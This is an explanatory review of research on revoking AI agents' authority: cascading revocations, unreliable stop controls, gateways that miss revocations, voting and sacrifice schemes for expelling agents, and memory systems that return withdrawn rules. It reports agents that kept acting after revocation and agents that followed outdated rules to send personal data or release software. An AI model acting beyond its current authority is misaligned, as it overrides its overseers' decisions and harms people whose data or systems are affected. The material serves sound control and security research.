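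Even a system that calculates each withdrawal correctly can get the bottom row wrong. When it tests the billing agent's link, the reminder agent still has a path through the scheduling agent. When it tests the scheduling agent's link, the reminder agent still has a path through the billing agent. Each test finds that nobody is cut off, so combining the results misses that the reminder agent loses both paths. The system gets the right answer if it removes both links before checking, or if it handles one withdrawal, updates the network, and then handles the other.

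Liu, Yu and Jiang tested 39,991 batches of two to four withdrawals on random networks of 80 agents. Adding up the separate answers for each withdrawal missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches, and as many as five. The networks were artificial and full of shared agents, so the rate in real systems could be very different. The error matters most after a security incident, when an administrator is likely to withdraw many delegations at once.

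Some designers prefer the cascade. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling what agents pass on to one another, requires a revocation to invalidate every grant that descends from the revoked one, so that a cancelled coordinator leaves no workers running. The effect is more limited if the system traces grants rather than agents. The reminder agent holds two separate grants and would lose only the one from billing. The texting agent would lose its only grant if that grant descends from billing's, and would then have to wait for the reminder agent to issue a new one under the scheduling agent's authority.

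### How common shared agents are

Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for linking agents, to see whether real workflow software produces such networks. In 13 of the 25, some agent received authority from more than one other agent, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisations. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single link. A full cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49.0%.

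The researchers wrote the workflows themselves, so 13 in 25 is not an estimate for agents in general. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 applications that other developers had built with LangGraph, and 31 of the graphs had a step that several other steps led to. Sharing of some kind therefore seems common, although a workflow step does not always involve passing on authority.

The rule assumes that any one path of delegation is enough. If the clinic lets an agent read diagnoses only when both managers approve, then either manager's withdrawal should end the access, but the rule would wrongly preserve it. The rule also fails when the reminder agent itself is the problem. If the billing agent withdraws because it has detected a leak, the reminder agent keeps its access through the scheduling agent, which may not have been told of the leak.

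A verifier at another company can't see the whole network, so Liu, Yu and Jiang have the revoker send it proof. For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof includes one path of signed, unrevoked links. For each agent that loses it, the agent's own operator signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so that nobody can make a live agent look cut off by omitting a delegation. The verifier rejected all 40 proofs forged this way. Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took almost half a second, but the verifier does this once per revocation, not at every request.

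The answer is exact only for the revocations that the verifier has seen. If the verifier has received notice of the billing agent's withdrawal but not yet of the scheduling agent's, the texting agent keeps its access. Liu, Yu and Jiang leave the delivery of these notices to other systems, so the number of requests accepted after the withdrawals still depends on the agent's speed, the delay and the lifetime of the agent's credential.

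### Same access today, opposite answers after a revocation

To apply any such rule, a system needs a record of who delegated to whom, not just a list of who has access now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two histories of one small organisation. In both, the organisation delegates to a manager agent, which delegates to a worker agent, and the worker schedules a data export. In the second, the organisation has also delegated to the worker directly. Before anything is revoked, the two cases look identical, since the same agents have access and each can pass it to the same others. If the organisation then revokes the manager's grant, the export should go ahead only in the second case, where the worker has its own grant.

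Choi and colleagues calculate how much a system must remember to get every such case right. Take one kind of permission and 100 agents below the root. If nobody can revoke anything, the system needs only one yes-or-no entry per agent, or about 100 bits. With revocation, each agent might hold a grant from the root or from any of the other 99 agents. That makes 100 possible grantors for each of 100 agents, and any of those 10,000 links could decide some future case. The requirement therefore rises to about 10,000 bits:

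$$N \;\text{bits without revocation}, \qquad N^2 \;\text{bits with it}$$

The 10,000 bits take up just over a kilobyte, which is very little for a database, and 100 separate permissions would need only about 125 kilobytes. To save more memory, a network could allow each agent only one grantor at a time. 100 agents would then need about 660 bits, based on a count of the possible arrangements. But the clinic's two managers could no longer both delegate to the reminder agent, so whichever one did could cut off the other's work by withdrawing the delegation.

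Ten thousand bits is harder to retain for a language model that keeps its history as a short summary. Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of histories that had the same current access, the same later revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly. Four open-weight models received a summary of events that a fixed program had cut to at most 256 tokens. Three got none of the 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When the researchers added a trusted decision on the request, the scores rose to 16, 16, 16 and 15. With a dummy decision in the same format that contained no information about the grants, all four scored zero.

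These scores reflect how much the summaries left out more than how well the models reason. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and none from the summaries. The two summaries in every pair were identical, so GPT-5.6 could not have used them to tell the histories apart.

Models also lost information when they kept the records themselves. In another test, two of the models read events eight at a time and updated a saved memory of up to 1,024 tokens. Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 4 answered 61. When given an exact record of the grants instead, they answered 94 and 88 correctly. The exact record always fit within the same limit, so the models did not lack space. In one set of cases, all of Gemma's memories failed because of broken dependencies, such as keeping a grant after dropping the grant it came from.

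The obvious remedy is to keep the record outside the model and have a verifier consult it before any action is executed. In 128 test runs where Qwen's decision was final, it attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all eight took effect. In another 128 runs with a strict check before execution, it again attempted eight, and none took effect. The check blocked the actions but did not make the model better at judging what it was allowed to do.

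### Why a received revocation may stop nothing

Even if the list of revoked agents is correct, the revocations still have to take effect on work that has already begun. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes an operator who cancels a task, gets a confirmation, revokes the token and sees the local program exit. But the task had already put a message in another company's queue and reserved something there. A remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation, and neither an expired token nor a missed heartbeat would recall the message.

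Common agent protocols and frameworks offer little guarantee that delegated work will stop when an operator tries to cancel it. *Airlock* (2026), a study of how to contain misbehaving groups of agents, compares their stop controls. In A2A, a protocol agents use to hand each other tasks, an operator can ask to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents keep working on messages they have already received, and the framework CrewAI has no stop command.

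Even a revocation that arrives safely may go no further than the machine that received it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, split the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway, the server that lets agents' calls through to tools, starts refusing them.
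6. No further changes occur during a set period of observation.

The researchers tested the gap after the fourth stage on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways, and they blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, so the issuer had good reason to think the revocation had worked. Its gateways let through all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225, and every one of those calls changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again on a second set of machines. Half the calls got through because the disconnected receiver served half the gateways, so the figure doesn't indicate how often such faults happen.

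A live agent took advantage of the same gap without being told to. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, and worked on file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 of its actions took effect.

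To confirm that a revocation is complete, an issuer needs a receipt from every gateway, which adds traffic and takes time. Storing 1,024 receipts took 3.8 seconds in the researchers' software. They also simulated 1,000 gateways with a second route for missing notices. When the main route failed for a fifth of the gateways, 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway got through, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a shared log. The second route took 8 messages per gateway instead of 6. When the main route failed for half of the gateways, it took 9.5, which was more than the researchers had set as acceptable.

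### Revocation just before the first change

An agent can also lose its authority between deciding to act and acting. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this with three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools: changing an address, processing a return and cancelling an order. The agent's permission was withdrawn just before it made its first change, without its being told. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 4 each ran all three tasks, and they made the change in all 12 runs. The benchmark's official scoring gave these runs full marks because it compares only the final state of the database. When the agents learned of the withdrawal in time from a status check, none made the change.

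A larger test shows how much depends on the agent being told. Its instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each of 36 runs, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice sent | Could ask for the status |
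|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's filters refused some of the requests. A notice worked well for the three strongest models. Only GPT-5.6 benefited much from the option of asking, since it asked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet asked in 12. Most of Qwen's failures despite a notice occurred in runs where it sent the preparation and the final change together, so the notice could not arrive between them.

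Notifying an agent that its authority has been withdrawn does not help if the withdrawal comes after the agent's last turn before the action runs. LangChain, a popular framework, creates this gap by design when a person has to approve an action. It pauses the agent, collects the approval, and then runs the action without checking whether anything changed during the pause or giving the model another turn to detect a change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all 28 actions whose authority had lapsed during such a pause were still carried out.

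### Checking at the moment of the change

Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes that the service making a change should check the authority for it in the same indivisible step. An earlier check leaves time for the permission to be revoked before the change is made. If the calendar server confirms the billing agent's permission, the administrator revokes it 5 milliseconds later, and the server cancels the appointment 5 milliseconds after that, the cancellation is unauthorised even though the check was correct. The server can close this gap by locking both the permission and the appointment while it checks and writes.

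The check accepts any complete approval, so it also handles the case with two managers. If the billing agent withdraws its approval while the scheduling agent's approval for the same action stands, the action goes ahead. But the server must not combine parts of two approvals into one. Suppose the scheduling agent approves a reminder letter, someone edits the letter, and the billing agent approves the new version but later withdraws. The scheduling agent's approval is still in force, and the billing agent's matches the current text, so a check that tested these two conditions separately would let the server send a letter that nobody now approves. The proposal avoids this by requiring all the evidence to belong to the same approval.

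In a test with coding agents, the permission check also allowed useful work to continue. GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and then published their code, but permission to publish to the live version was withdrawn partway through. The agents published to the live version in all 12 runs without the check and in none of the 12 runs with it. In 11 of the runs with the check, the agent instead published to a test version, which it had separate approval to use and which its instructions named as the fallback.

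The check is harder when one service holds the permission and another makes the change, because neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and expires quickly. Like a lease, the reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the administrator revokes the permission in the meantime.

Shorter reservations narrow that window but can expire before honest agents use them. With 16 agents working on separate records in the cloud, about 96% of actions finished in time with a 100-millisecond limit, and nearly all did with a 300-millisecond limit. None finished in time with a 10-millisecond limit, which was tested on a single desktop computer. The delay per action was modest, at roughly 50 milliseconds for the whole exchange, and the software that picks a valid approval took less than 1 millisecond of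 that.

The overhead is far higher for agents that share a record. When 16 agents tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded. Each approval covered the record as it stood, so the first change made the other 15 approvals out of date, and a longer reservation didn't help. The other 15 agents would have to read the record again and get new approval, which might mean asking a person 15 times. The check also refused some harmless actions because of changes to parts of the record that the agent had never read. Tying each approval to only the facts that matter avoided such refusals in nine test cases, but someone has to work out which facts matter for every kind of action.

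### Waiting until everything has stopped

A check at the moment of change protects one service at a time. It doesn't tell the clinic when it is safe to assume that nothing more will happen under the billing agent's old authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a shutdown procedure that ends with a certificate to that effect:

1. The issuer retires the grant, so that nobody can create or extend authority under it.
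2. Every service that could still make a change sets a barrier against work under the retired grant.
3. Each service goes through its unfinished tasks, queued messages and reservations, and closes each one or moves it to another valid grant.
4. A coordinator matches every message that one service sent to another with a record of what became of it.

The last step is needed because two services can both truthfully report that they have nothing left to do. The first may check its outgoing messages just before it sends a message to the second, and the second may check its incoming messages just before that message arrives.

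The third step settles the two-manager problem for work in progress. Suppose the reminder agent has a batch of texts queued under the billing agent's authority. It can't keep sending them just because the scheduling agent also trusts it. Requests for deposits have to stop because only the billing agent could approve them. Appointment reminders can continue once the system reapproves the same texts, with nothing added, under the scheduling agent's grant.

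The tests tried parts of this procedure against a change that an agent had already scheduled. The change went through in both runs that used only a cancellation, and in a run where the issuer had also retired the grant. The change failed in both runs that added a barrier at the service making it. The barrier is therefore the part that stops late changes, although these tests ran on one machine with stand-ins for outside services.

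Such a certificate requires every service involved to cooperate. If one of them can't list its unfinished work or set a barrier, the verdict is "indeterminate", and waiting won't change it to a pass. That verdict is accurate, but it means a single vendor with an old system can leave the clinic uncertain indefinitely. The clinic can then hold back everything that depends on the answer, or carry on and accept the risk.

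*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents (2026)*, a survey, describes the same choice for agents that share a budget. Suppose an agent orders supplies and the connection times out before the seller confirms. If the system releases the money it had set aside, another agent may buy the same supplies again. If it holds the money until someone learns what happened, it may block purchases the clinic needs. A refund can make up for a duplicate order, but there is no comparable remedy when an agent sends out patient records after losing the right to read them.

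## Who may expel an agent: votes, sacrifice and false accusation

The clinic's administrator can withdraw the billing agent's authority because the administrator granted it. In a network without an administrator, the agents have to expel bad neighbours themselves, and any agent with that power could use it to falsely accuse a good neighbour. Engineers studied this problem in the 2000s in *ad hoc networks*, where devices such as battlefield sensors or cars connect directly to any device in range. An enemy can capture a sensor, copy its keys and replace it with one that sends false data.

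A sensor's neighbours are often best placed to detect its misbehaviour, but nobody else may be able to check their reports. *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a device that accuses another of reporting inconsistent locations. If the second device denies it, even a trusted base station can conclude only that one of the two is misbehaving.

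### Voting a neighbour out

Chan, Gligor and colleagues (2005), in *On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks*, let a device's neighbours vote it out. Their scheme splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them, say four, reveal it, while three reveal nothing. Each piece serves as one vote:

1. Before deployment, the owner creates a secret for each device, splits it into votes and stores these, locked, on other devices that might become its neighbours.
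2. When two devices connect, each gives the other the key that unlocks the votes against itself. A device that refuses loses the connection.
3. A device that detects misbehaviour broadcasts its vote around the target's neighbourhood. The first vote starts a timer.
4. If four votes arrive in time, the neighbours reconstruct the secret and broadcast a short code computed from it to the whole network.
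5. Every device that shares a key with the target checks the code and deletes that key. If too few votes arrive, they lapse, and the next round of voting uses a new secret.

The timer matters because honest devices make mistakes. In an earlier version of the scheme, votes never lapsed. Chan and colleagues estimate that an honest device would then last less than three months on average if it attracted one mistaken vote a month and three votes were enough to expel it. If votes lapsed after an hour, the device would be expelled only if three mistaken votes fell within an hour or two of each other. If mistakes are independent, the chance that any one is followed by two more in that time is only a few in a million.

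Because of the locks, a captured device can vote only against devices it has connected to. Chan and colleagues also assume that devices stay where they are. Four captured devices in one place can still expel an honest neighbour. The scheme has to allow this, because the rest of the network can't tell this apart from four honest devices expelling a captured one.

### One accuser, two expulsions

In *Suicide for the Common Good* (2006), Clulow and Moore point out that a false vote costs the voter nothing. An attacker can also escape a four-vote rule by misbehaving in front of only three neighbours. They propose letting a single device expel another at the price of its own membership:

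1. A device detects a neighbour misbehaving.
2. It broadcasts a signed note naming both itself and the neighbour.
3. Every other device checks the signature and stops dealing with both of them.

The accuser's loss makes the accusation believable. One witness is enough, and nobody has to wait for a count.

An attacker could misbehave in front of many honest devices so that they sacrifice themselves at once, which Moore and colleagues call a flypaper attack. To limit the losses, each device waits a random time before sending its note, and if several devices accuse the same culprit, only the earliest note counts. In their simulation of 1,000 devices, two simultaneous notes raised the work of sending and checking by about half, which is manageable. A divided network is harder to protect, because one attacker can lead an honest device in each part to sacrifice itself. Moore and colleagues suggest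 restoring all but the first of these devices once the parts reconnect.

The exchange makes sense only if devices are worth about the same. Clulow and Moore would not let a tiny sensor expel a base station. In the clinic, a hijacked reminder agent could expel the scheduling agent and stop all bookings.

### Ten neighbours and four votes

Suppose ten agents are all neighbours, some of them are attackers working together, and four votes expel an agent. The table shows how many honest agents the attackers could expel:

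| Attackers | Honest agents | Expelled by voting | Expelled by voting, if each agent has one vote in total | Expelled by sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With up to three attackers, voting protects every honest agent and sacrifice does not. With four, the attackers use voting to expel all six honest agents one after another, so only attackers remain. Under sacrifice, each of the four attackers gives up its own place to expel one honest agent, which leaves two honest agents and no attackers.

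The result of voting also depends on who acts first. Six honest agents have enough votes to expel all four attackers without losing anyone, if they notice them in time. Under sacrifice, removing four attackers also removes four honest agents, whichever side acts first.

A threshold of five or six votes would be ideal against four attackers, because the honest agents could reach it and the attackers could not. At seven, neither side could expel anyone. But nobody knows the number of attackers in advance. Allowing each agent only one vote in total limits abuse, as the fourth column shows, but six honest agents could then expel only one of the four attackers.

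All these figures assume that each attacker has one identity. An attacker who can register four names has four votes, and under sacrifice an attacker can expel six honest agents with six throwaway names. Chan and colleagues and Clulow and Moore both rely on other mechanisms to prevent false identities. That is a large assumption, because Moore demonstrated an attack on the key scheme behind Chan and colleagues' vote in which colluding devices reused selected keys to create many false identities.

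### Waiting for someone else to pay

Honest agents may also decline to act. *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) studies cars that warn each other of hazards and are in contact only briefly. Each car has a limited supply of temporary identities from a central authority. When it detects an attacker, it can abstain and lose nothing, vote and lose a little, or sacrifice one identity to expel the attacker without other cars' votes. Every car nearby benefits from the expulsion, so each does best if it leaves the job to the others, which economists call the free-rider problem.

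In the model, cars take turns and can see what earlier cars chose. Suppose ten cars detect an attacker, four votes expel it, and a car loses 0.02 of an identity by voting. If the attacker would do fixed harm worth 0.5 to each car, the first six cars abstain because they know the last four will vote. When Raya and colleagues simulated this game, the cars expelled nobody, because the last ones drove out of range before their turn.

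Cars behave differently if the harm grows while they wait. If each turn of delay costs every car 0.1, waiting is more expensive than voting, and the first four cars vote at once. Raya and colleagues built a protocol called RevoGame on this version. Each car estimates the conditions around it and works out whether to abstain, vote or sacrifice an identity. To choose the number of votes, *n*, the protocol minimises

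$$n + \frac{M}{n}$$

where *M* is the number of attackers. The first term is the time it takes to collect the votes. The second is the number of honest cars the attackers could expel if each had one vote to spend. The total is lowest when *n* is the square root of *M*, so four attackers call for two votes. If attackers could vote against every neighbour, as in the ten-agent example, the formula would badly understate the abuse.

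In the simulation of 303 vehicles in Manhattan, the formula usually required only one vote. RevoGame expelled slightly more attackers than pure sacrifice did, and fewer honest cars. A fixed rule of five votes was the slowest, but it protected honest cars best when attackers were few. The simulated attackers colluded to expel honest cars, but they did not choose strategically between voting and sacrifice. *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*, by Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues, later added incentives meant to guarantee that cars expel attackers even when the attackers collude.

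Expulsion in this design is temporary, which makes a one-vote rule less risky. Nearby cars ignore the accused car and report it to the central authority, which makes the lasting decision.

In the simulation, each car sent a message every 0.3 seconds, so if 1% of honest messages looked false, an honest car would appear guilty about once every 30 seconds. Raya and colleagues found that many honest cars could be expelled at error rates that high, so they assumed a rate of 0.01%, or one false alarm about every 50 minutes. They suggest reaching that rate by requiring several bad messages before a car accuses another.

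### Three bad rounds in a row

*IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) applies the same caution to trust scores. Vehicles that witness a hazard check other vehicles' reports against what they saw and send their ratings to a central authority. Every 50 seconds, the authority combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each vehicle. It expels a vehicle that scores below 0.39 in three consecutive rounds.

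IPEK targets attackers that report potholes honestly and then lie about accidents. If a vehicle rated 0.8 by a witness lies about a serious event in a critical place, its rating drops to 0.265, and it needs 43 correct reports about trivial events to recover.

The tests simulated 150 vehicles for 1,000 seconds. In the main test, about a quarter were attackers. They hid serious hazards, gave honest vehicles the worst rating and gave each other the best. The delay in the table runs from an attacker's first chance to lie until its expulsion.

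| Rounds in a row below 0.39 | Honest vehicles expelled | Attackers expelled | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4% (about 24) | 98.2% | 137 seconds |
| 3 | 7.8% (about 9) | 89.5% | 251 seconds |
| 5 | 2.4% (about 3) | 69.8% | 368 seconds |

Using three rounds instead of one saves about 15 honest vehicles and nearly doubles the delay. Five rounds save another six, but about 11 of the 38 attackers are still active when the simulation ends. A longer run might have caught more.

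Across eight kinds of attack, with up to a quarter of vehicles attacking, IPEK expelled between 0.9% and 15.5% of honest vehicles. The beta reputation system, used without forgetting, expelled between 7.8% and 49.7%, though it usually caught attackers sooner. Part of this gap comes from the cut-offs, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut set for one kind of attack and kept for the others. When attackers lied constantly, the two systems ranked vehicles about equally well, but the beta system's cut-off was too strict.

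False accusation did far more damage than false reports. When 40% of vehicles were attackers that lied only about hazards, IPEK expelled fewer than 1% of honest vehicles. When the same share always lied, in both their reports and their ratings, it expelled every honest vehicle and only 5% of the attackers. IPEK discounts ratings from vehicles that regularly disagree with the other witnesses. This works while most witnesses are honest, but when most are attackers, IPEK discounts the honest vehicles' ratings instead. The system broke down when colluding attackers made up about a third of all vehicles.

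Expulsion can speed up the collapse, because removing an honest vehicle leaves one fewer witness. With 30% of vehicles lying constantly, IPEK was worse at distinguishing attackers from honest vehicles with expulsion on than with it off. An expelled vehicle also can't recover, because the authority stops processing ratings of it.

An attacker that can follow its own score could evade the three-round rule by repeatedly misbehaving for two rounds and then recovering for one. None of the eight attacks used this pattern. Abasıkeleş-Turgut also assumes a trustworthy central authority, reliable messages and no false identities.

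### Agents that can be copied and that err together

The assumption that identities are scarce fails more easily for language-model agents than for cars. An operator can start a hundred copies in minutes, and if each copy has a vote, the operator can control the vote. Sacrifice doesn't solve this, because an agent that can return under a new name gives up nothing. A network could instead give each operator one vote, however many agents it runs, and require an accuser to give up something a new copy can't restore, such as a deposit or the operator's own registration. This resembles Zhu and Wang's proposal to divide a spending allowance among an agent's successors.

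Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten neighbours see an honest agent send an odd but harmless message, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for an attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that four or more vote against the agent is about 0.1%. If all ten run the same model and always err together, the chance is 5%. A higher threshold would not help, because all ten would vote the same way. Using voters built on different models would help to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

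Under sacrifice, independent errors are worse than shared ones. The chance that at least one of the ten agents makes a false accusation is 40%, and each false accusation removes two honest agents from the network. If the ten always err together, the chance falls to 5%, the same as for voting.

Sacrifice has two further problems with language-model agents. Clulow and Moore require that honest devices rarely accuse each other, but an attacker could use a malicious message to make the billing agent accuse the scheduling agent, expelling both without losing anything itself. Sacrifice also requires agents to put the network's interest above their own. That is reasonable if one clinic owns them all, but an insurer is unlikely to let its agent give up its membership to protect somebody else's network.

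Clulow and Moore intend sacrifice for cases where no one can produce proof that everybody can check, and they note that such proof requires many resource-intensive signatures. Unlike a small sensor, an agent on an ordinary server can easily sign every message. If the billing agent sends the clinic and the insurer different signed totals for the same invoice, anyone with both copies can prove it, and no vote is needed. But signatures can't show that an agent failed to send something, or that a wrong answer was deliberate.

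For those cases, temporary expulsion is the RevoGame rule that suits agents best. One or two accusations could suspend an agent from risky work for an hour while its operator or another independent party checks the evidence. A falsely accused agent would then lose an hour's work. Even an hour is too long for an agent ordering blood for surgery, so the network would need a substitute ready before it allowed such suspensions.

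### Expulsion by refusing renewal

Moore and colleagues propose that each device lose its access unless it wins re-election at regular intervals. Its neighbours hold pieces of its next access token, and it has to collect enough of them to rebuild the token before the current period ends. A neighbour that distrusts the device deletes the pieces it holds. A bad device keeps its access until the period ends, but nobody has to broadcast an accusation or organise a vote.

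Attackers can abuse this too, by withholding their pieces from an honest device. If a device has ten neighbours, the number of attackers they need depends on how many approvals a renewal takes:

| Approvals needed | Attackers who can block an honest device | Attackers who can keep a bad device in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 |

When renewal requires seven approvals, four attackers can remove an honest device, just as they can under the four-vote rule. An offline neighbour can't vote to remove a device, but it can't approve a renewal either, so if two honest neighbours are offline, two attackers are enough to block the renewal. An attacker who can jam messages may be able to block it without any accomplices among the neighbours.

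Deletion is also permanent, so neighbours who discover that they were wrong can't reverse a refusal. Moore and colleagues mention a milder form in which a neighbour deletes only the pieces for the next few periods, after which the device can return.

In their simpler alternative, each device regularly broadcasts a signed list of the neighbours it trusts and sets its own threshold for how many lists a neighbour must appear on. A cautious device might drop a neighbour as soon as one other device does, while a more lenient one might keep dealing with any neighbour that two others still list. An attacker that leaves an honest device off its list can therefore make cautious devices drop that device, but lenient ones will keep dealing with it.

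## Agent memory that returns withdrawn rules

When a network expels an agent, the other agents stop dealing with it. A withdrawn rule can be harder to remove, because an agent built on a language model may have stored it in memory as plain text. Suppose the clinic once told its agents that one reviewer is enough to approve an update to its booking website. That sentence works like a grant of permission, and agents may keep acting on it after the clinic changes the rule.

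### How agents remember between sessions

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers add a separate memory system. It picks out facts from conversations and documents and stores them. When someone asks a question later, it searches the store and pastes the closest matches into the model's prompt.

The search usually goes by meaning. Software called an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The memory system compares the question, *q*, with each stored fact, *m*:

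$$\text{similarity}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point the same way. The system returns the facts with the highest scores, perhaps the top ten.

This formula doesn't account for whether a fact is still true. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. The old and new statements match a question about the port almost equally well. Comparing the statements with each other doesn't reveal the contradiction either. Among 98 labelled pairs, contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 and rewordings of the same fact 0.800, because a new port number changes only one word while a rewording changes many. Yadav's company sells a memory system, but this result doesn't depend on the product.

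### Why systems keep outdated facts

When a memory system finds that a new fact contradicts an old one, it can delete the old fact or keep it and mark it invalid. *Mem0* (2025) describes the first approach, in which a language model decides whether to add, update, delete or ignore each fact. *Zep*, by Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), describes the second. Zep stores four timestamps with each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it invalid.

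The four timestamps are useful in an audit. Suppose the clinic withdraws the one-reviewer rule on Monday, an agent approves an update after one review on Tuesday, and the memory system learns of the withdrawal on Thursday. An auditor can see from the record that the approval broke the rule in force, but also that the agent had no way of knowing. If the system had deleted the old rule, the clinic could not reconstruct this. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) reports the argument that outdated facts also help with ordinary questions about the past, such as when a user mentions a former job. A system also needs a history of grants to work out who keeps access after a revocation.

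A mark does nothing by itself, however. Some part of the system has to read it before the old fact reaches the agent.

### Testing five memory systems

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agent memory returns withdrawn rules. In each of nine scenarios, they gave five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) an old rule that allowed something harmful and a new rule that forbade it. Nine language models then made the decisions, with ten trials for each combination of scenario and model.

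In the scenario about software releases, a trial went as follows:

1. The researchers stored the old rule, under which one reviewer was enough, and the new rule, which forbade releases on that basis. Where the system allowed it, they marked the old rule as revoked.
2. A user asked an ordinary question about a release.
3. The memory system returned the closest records.
4. The agent read them and either approved the release or did not.

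The agent saw only the text of each record, not its date or status. Shen and colleagues describe this as the standard way to build such applications. An agent that received both rules therefore had no information about which was current. On the two systems that returned both, agents approved the release in 140 of 180 trials.

The researchers also ran a second version of the test, in which each system read plain text about the change and had to work out for itself that the old rule no longer held. The two versions exposed different faults:

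| System | Old rule marked or replaced by the researchers | System had to detect the change from text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it, with its revoked status visible to the application | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Withheld it by default, but returned it after a change to one setting | Recorded none |
| langmem, cognee | Deleted it | Recorded none and kept both rules |
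| Zep | Could not be tested this way | Recorded 6 of 9, but hid the status from the application |

These are three separate failures. In the first, the system never records the revocation, so both rules look current. In the second, which affected Zep, the system records the revocation but doesn't expose it to the application, so the application can't filter out the old rule. In the third, the application can read the revocation record, but the default search doesn't use it.

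The Zep result applies to the community edition. Zep's current documentation, *Facts*, describes a product that includes each fact's dates in the text it prepares for the model.

### How often agents obeyed the old rule

Graphiti and the altered version of mem0 returned the old rule for every scenario and ranked it above the new one. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. The rate varied greatly between scenarios:

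| What the old rule allowed or ordered | Did the agent's instructions forbid it? | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sending personal data to outside vendors | No | 94.4% |
| Undoing a release immediately after any failure | No | 87.8% |
| Releasing software after one review | No | 77.8% |
| Granting access, as a stored instruction | No | 63.9% |
| Deleting all backups after a suspected breach | Yes | 46.1% |
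| Reading full card numbers aloud | Yes | 13.9% |
| Large transfers by one operator | Yes | 3.9% |
| Skipping a login check when in a hurry | Yes | 0.6% |
| Deleting audit logs after 24 hours | Yes | 0% |

Explicit instructions may have helped, but the scenarios also differ in other ways. Some of the actions in the lower half look harmful regardless of the rules, and the researchers never ran the same scenario both with and without the instruction.

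All nine models were affected. Grok-4-Fast took the unsafe action in 15% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 33% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 60%, and the rates had no clear link to general ability. Newer models might have different rates, but they could not work out which rule was current from text that doesn't contain the answer. A low rate may only mean that a model prefers the stricter of two rules, because the stricter rule was always the current one in this study. If the clinic had relaxed a rule instead, a cautious model would have followed the old one.

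To get the 42 to 44% figures, the researchers had to switch off a filter that is on by default in mem0, and they wrote both of the Graphiti records themselves. When Graphiti had to extract the rules from plain text, agents took the unsafe action in only 10% of trials, though with Zep the figure was still 45%. The researchers think the old rules ranked first because they were worded more absolutely. But the researchers wrote those rules, so a real company's old rules might not rank as high.

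### Filtering before the agent reads

Shen and colleagues then tried several defences on Graphiti and the altered mem0, with 1,620 trials for each:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current rules | 18.1% |
| Leaving revoked records out of the search | 0% |
| The researchers' own guard | 0% |

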